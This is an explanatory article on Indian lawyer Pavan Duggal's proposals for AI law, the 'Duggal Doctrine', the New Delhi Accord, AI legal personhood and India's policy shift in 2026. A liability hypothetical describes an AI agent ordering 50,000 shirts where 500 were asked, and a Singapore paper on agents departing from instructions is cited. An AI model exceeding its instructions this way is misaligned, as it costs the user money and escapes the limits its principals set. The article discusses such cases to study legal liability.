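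By 2026 the claim had expanded to six chatbots, with Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek added. Udemy's page describes them as having "independently validated" Duggal as the world's foremost authority on AI law, whereas Bard's earlier answer was about a different field. The page still lists Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini in early 2024, so this part of the claim is probably based on the old answer.

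Such answers are weak evidence. A chatbot bases its reply on patterns in its training text and often on web pages it looks up. Duggal's biography, which often includes the "top four" line, is on his own site, on pages hosted by the ITU and ADNDRC, on Udemy and in the descriptions of his books. Careful comparisons of the world's cyber lawyers are much rarer, so a chatbot asked to name the best one may repeat what Duggal has published about himself. Agreement among six chatbots is also weaker evidence than agreement among six independent sources, because the chatbots learn from and search much of the same web.

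Happenstance, a networking site, also repeats the chatbot claim in its summary of Duggal, apparently citing his own website. Other chatbots can then find the claim on a site that looks independent and repeat it.

The chatbots' answers also depend on how the question is worded. "Who is the top cyber lawyer in the world?" favours a person whose pages use almost exactly those words. A question about leading scholars of internet law would probably bring up Lessig first, and one that mentioned India would favour Duggal again. The same question can also produce different names on different days. Udemy's page does not give the questions or the full answers, so nobody can repeat the exercise. A fairer test would put several neutral questions to each chatbot many times, in new conversations, and count how often Duggal came first. That would still mainly measure how prominent he is online, not how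 good a lawyer he is.

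## From cyberlaw to proposals for AI law

Duggal came to AI law through cyberlaw and still treats it as part of the same field. An undated web page of the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, which he has led since June 2018, quotes his definition of AI law as an "emerging sub-discipline, within the Cyberlaw umbrella". The Hub's purpose was to follow court cases, proposed laws and ethical norms concerning AI. It seems to have been small. Its workshop proposal to the Internet Governance Forum (2019), a yearly United Nations meeting, listed Duggal as organiser, moderator, online moderator, rapporteur and one of three speakers. One question proposed for discussion was whether AI needs legal recognition, and Duggal later said that it does.

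His books followed the technology closely. On Udemy's page, the series starts with *Artificial Intelligence & Cyber Security Law* (2018), although he already had a paperback on AI law on sale in 2017. He published three books on chatbots in 2023. One, *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, deals with "hallucination liability", the question of who is legally responsible for false statements that a chatbot makes up. *Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law* (2024) is about AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, and covers their authority to enter contracts. *AGI and Law* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

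The profile describes the topics of these books more fully than their conclusions. Duggal's slides for a talk from the same period, *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, are more specific. In the slides, which are undated but were made after the release of GPT-4, he warned auditors that they would face the legal consequences if they used ChatGPT for an audit and got it wrong. This is ordinary professional liability, in which the person who uses the tool is responsible for the result.

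### Stretching the IT Act

Duggal set out his case for a new statute most fully in *India's AI Legal Crisis*, published by Outlook India in February 2026 while India was hosting an international AI summit. He argues that courts and regulators have to apply the IT Act to AI, machine learning and automated decisions, even though it has no provisions on them.

He had used this kind of argument before. The 2001 guide to the Act, which he probably wrote, mostly listed what the Act left out. In the profile ITU published in 2024, he makes the same complaint about cybersecurity and describes the Act as "mainly aimed at e-commerce and e-governance".

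A statute can cover technology that it does not mention, just as a law against fraud covers fraud by telephone even if Parliament passed it before telephones existed. In *X v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court dealt with much of the case under the existing Act. Duggal's argument is stronger where the Act's categories do not fit. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Its owner has no protection under the section unless it counts as an intermediary, in which case it gets a protection that Parliament designed for a different kind of business. Until the courts decide, neither the company nor anyone it harms can be sure whether the section applies.

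In February 2026, the government amended the rules under the Act to make services label AI-generated content or lose their immunity. Duggal called this a "genuine step forward", but pointed out that the amendment still relied on the intermediary framework.

He also argues that voluntary standards reach the wrong companies, because security, transparency and audits cost money and the firms that adopt them are mostly those already inclined to be careful. That is plausible, though customers and ordinary negligence claims put some pressure on less careful firms too. His comparison with other countries is weaker, because the six jurisdictions he counts as having dedicated laws include both the European Union and Hungary, where the EU's AI Act already applies.

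### The Duggal Doctrine

On 24 July 2025, at a summit in New Delhi, Duggal presented ten principles for countries to use in writing AI laws. He calls them the Duggal Doctrine. Udemy's page explains the principles only briefly, but it shows roughly who would have to do what.

Developers would have the most technical work. *Accountability-by-design* would require them to build audit features and ways of explaining decisions into a system from the start. *Transparency and explainability* would require that people affected by a decision can understand it, especially when it concerns their rights or livelihoods. Under *algorithmic accountability*, both developers and deployers, the companies that put a system into use, would answer for how the system works, the data it uses and the results it produces.

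*Human-centric governance* would also require deployers to respect human dignity and autonomy in fields such as healthcare, finance and elections. *Supply-chain accountability* would divide legal responsibility among developers, deployers and platforms, so that a bank could not avoid a claim about its loan software by saying it had bought the software from somebody else.

The other five principles are mostly instructions to states:

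- *Liability attribution* asks them to settle who is responsible when AI causes harm.
- *AGI preparedness* asks for safety boards, advance notice and international coordination before AGI arrives.
- *Cross-border accountability* asks for rules on jurisdiction, mutual recognition agreements and perhaps international arbitration.
- *Digital sovereignty* asks each state to apply its law to every AI system used on its territory, wherever the system comes from.
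- *Future-proof regulation* asks for broad principles that governments update regularly, in place of detailed rules that soon go out of date.

The profile calls Duggal's AI principles the first coherent global framework "conceived by a practising litigator from the Global South". The claim needs that qualification because international bodies had published AI principles years earlier. In *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism*, Duggal (2026) cites those of the OECD and UNESCO and objects that nobody can enforce them against companies operating across borders. His own principles cannot be enforced either until a legislature enacts them.

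That article also explains why sovereignty matters so much to him. A company may train a model in one country, host it in another and sell it from a third, leaving someone in a fourth who is wrongly refused credit because of it with no realistic remedy. Duggal calls the export of unregulated AI to developing countries "algorithmic colonialism". A national law would give that person a claim, but collecting from a company with no assets in the country would still be difficult.

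The liability principle lists the developer, the deployer, the operator and the AI system itself as possible defendants, but does not specify how a court should choose among them.

### Who adopted the New Delhi Accord

According to Udemy's page, the New Delhi Accord on AI "formally endorses" the doctrine. The Accord is the outcome document of Duggal's own summit, where he presented the doctrine, chaired the meeting and gave the keynote. It collected the recommendations that speakers made in the sessions. Digital Terminal's *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech*, which reads like a press release, lists the organisers as his law firm, the Hub and the Global Artificial Intelligence Law and Governance Institute, another body he founded. The article names no government that signed or adopted the Accord.

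Udemy's page also describes the Accord as "backed by" India's law ministry. Digital Terminal reports that the ministry's legislative department supported the summit, which is a weaker endorsement than backing the resulting text. In his opening address, the department's secretary, Rajiv Mani, favoured self-regulation and "minimal enabling regulation". Several of Duggal's principles would need binding law, so the speech is hard to read as support for the whole doctrine.

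The Accord is easy to confuse with the New Delhi Declaration, an intergovernmental text from the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the Declaration among its official documents, and Duggal writes that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it.

His later meetings produced more documents like the Accord. In November 2025, participants in the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity adopted its *Outcome Document*. In May 2026 he launched the International AI Accountability Forum with a charter, a "compact" for states and a declaration of rights. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions* describes the forum as a permanent multilateral institution and reports that 12 of its 21 council seats are for developing states,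 but does not name any state that has joined.

### Legal personhood and the ruinous order

Duggal proposes a limited form of legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, for AI. According to Udemy's page, he compares it to corporate personhood and does not want AI systems to have the equivalent of human rights. Companies are legal persons, so they can sign contracts and be sued, and their shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, states gave companies this separate legal existence to encourage investment and make large transactions easier.

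His reason, given in Outlook, is that a victim has no meaningful recourse if an AI system causes harm by itself and nobody can identify the developer, deployer or user as responsible. If the system had legal status, the victim could at least sue it.

Suppose a clothing shop asks an AI agent to restock 500 shirts at 300 rupees each, and the agent orders 50,000. The supplier ships them in good faith and wants its 15 million rupees. The shop can sell the 49,500 extra shirts for 100 rupees each, so it stands to lose 9.9 million. The shop (the user) rents the agent from a software company (the deployer), which runs it on a model made by another company (the developer).

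The simplest rule treats the agent as the shop's tool and makes the shop pay. The IT Act already tends toward this rule, since Section 11 attributes an electronic record to a person if it came from a system programmed on that person's behalf to operate automatically. Duggal's statement that the legal status of AI agents in India is "entirely undefined" is therefore slightly overstated, though Parliament is very unlikely to have had in mind software that chooses quantities itself.

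The shop could try to recover its loss from the deployer, perhaps by arguing that the service had no spending limit and never asked for confirmation. But the contract may cap the deployer's liability at, say, a year's fees. To succeed against the developer, the shop would probably have to prove that a fault in the model, which it cannot inspect, caused the error. Duggal worries about this gap, in which each company blames the other and the shop might recover nothing.

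Making the agent a legal person makes it easy for the shop to find someone to sue, but the agent may not be able to pay. If the deployer has put 1 million rupees into the agent's account, the shop collects that and still loses 8.9 million. The shop may even be worse off than before, because the deployer can now argue that the agent made the mistake and that the deployer is no more liable than a shareholder. Companies would then have a reason to give their riskiest work to agents with almost no assets.

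That is the main objection to AI personhood. Parliament could answer it by requiring every agent to carry insurance and keeping the deployer liable for any losses the insurance doesn't cover. But it could instead require the deployer to buy the insurance, and the shop would get the same money without creating a new kind of legal person.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related argument in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Indian law has long recognised persons that are not human, including Hindu idols, which can own temple property. Rajagopalan points out that such persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent can act without one. On this view, the practical task is to ensure that the law can reach a responsible human, and personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient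 for that.

Singapore's technology and media agency, the IMDA, gathered lawyers between March and May 2026 to discuss who should bear the loss when an AI agent departs from its instructions. In its paper, the agency takes the position that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully be held accountable.

Duggal does not directly answer the shield objection in the works discussed here, but his 2026 proposals indirectly answer most of it. Digital Terminal reported from the May forum that he holds people more accountable for an AI system the more autonomy they give it. He rejects "the algorithm did it" as a defence and would count a system's opacity against its owner. More autonomous agents would have to keep tamper-proof logs of their decisions for 24 to 84 months. The forum's compact would also reverse the burden of proof in cases of harm by AI.

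These rules would help the shop, because the log might show where 500 became 50,000 and the deployer would probably have to prove that its service was not to blame. Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026), an account of a later meeting that Duggal convened, places liability on those with the "principal benefit" and "principal control". It is less clear who would finally pay under that test, since the shop benefits from the orders but the deployer controls the spending limits.

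The rules also weaken the case for legal personhood. If the people behind an agent always remain liable, the agent does not need to be a legal person for the victim to recover damages. Personhood might still be useful in other ways, such as letting an agent hold a fund for claims, but Duggal's published argument for it is based on liability.

### The demands of 2026

In May 2026 Duggal told the news agency ANI that the IT Act was "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and that India needed a dedicated law. Asianet Newsable, which carried the interview, reports that he also wanted rules to keep Indians' data in the country and a National AI Accountability Authority to hold algorithms to the law and give remedies to people they harm. But he warned against over-regulation and called for "minimal regulation" with clear rules.

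This is hard to reconcile with the compact he launched the same month, which has 13 mandatory obligations for states, including compulsory impact assessments. A short statute could set up the authority and leave the details to later rules, and according to Udemy's page, he wants Parliament to delegate such powers to the government. That would shorten the law, but the regulation would not be minimal for a company facing a reversed burden of proof and years of compulsory record-keeping.

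In June he opened the second of his New Delhi summits with another call for a comprehensive AI law. Amar Patnaik, a former member of the upper house of Parliament, told the summit that companies could collect data for one purpose and an AI system could then reuse it for another, The Week reported. He added that many systems lack a clear audit trail, which makes it difficult to enforce India's existing data protection law.

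By September, Duggal was concentrating on AI agents. *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026) quotes his forecast that AGI might arrive by the end of the year or early the next. Duggal said that no country had yet passed a law specifically on AI agents and that Singapore's guidelines were voluntary. He wanted India to legislate first and set an example for other developing countries.

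### The government's position

The government had started from the opposite view. In July 2025, the month of Duggal's first summit, the ministry for information technology set up a committee to write AI guidelines and told it to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau. The ministry published the guidelines that November, with seven "sutras", or guiding principles. An article on Mondaq describes the decision not to propose a separate statute as a clear policy choice in favour of innovation.

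The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, moved away from this position in June 2026. He told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law long predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary. On 3 July the ministry's most senior official, S. Krishnan, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. He said the ministry would start looking at this and could prepare a draft, but gave no date and did not say that drafting had begun.

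Vaishnaw's reason is close to the one Duggal gave in February, but it is an obvious point to make about a statute from 2000. Krishnan also said that he and the minister had both said earlier that they would look at AI regulation when the time was right.

Attention then turned to what the law should contain. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argued in September that India should adopt the EU's approach of matching obligations to risk and should hold the state to the same standard as business. The second point is a useful test of Duggal's proposals, which deal at length with states as regulators but less with harm caused by a government department's own software.

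The newest official text is narrower and consists of draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications, which the telecom regulator released on 30 October. Rai (2026) discussed them in *TRAI & AI* in late November. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft AI bill.

Udemy's page states that drafts of India's proposed AI legislation "reportedly incorporate clauses influenced by the Duggal Doctrine". This is puzzling because the page refers to the forum of 14 May 2026 as a future event, so it dates from at least seven weeks before Krishnan said that the ministry could prepare a draft. The claim might refer to a bill from an individual member of Parliament or an unpublished government text, but the page identifies neither. The page also claims that parliamentary committee reports refer to Duggal's ideas, without naming a report.

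The profile cites no official document that credits Duggal, and The Pioneer's account of Vaishnaw's and Krishnan's remarks does not mention him. But he has some access to the officials who would work on a bill. Manoj Kumar, an additional secretary in the law ministry's legislative department, spoke at both the May forum and the later meeting on developing countries.
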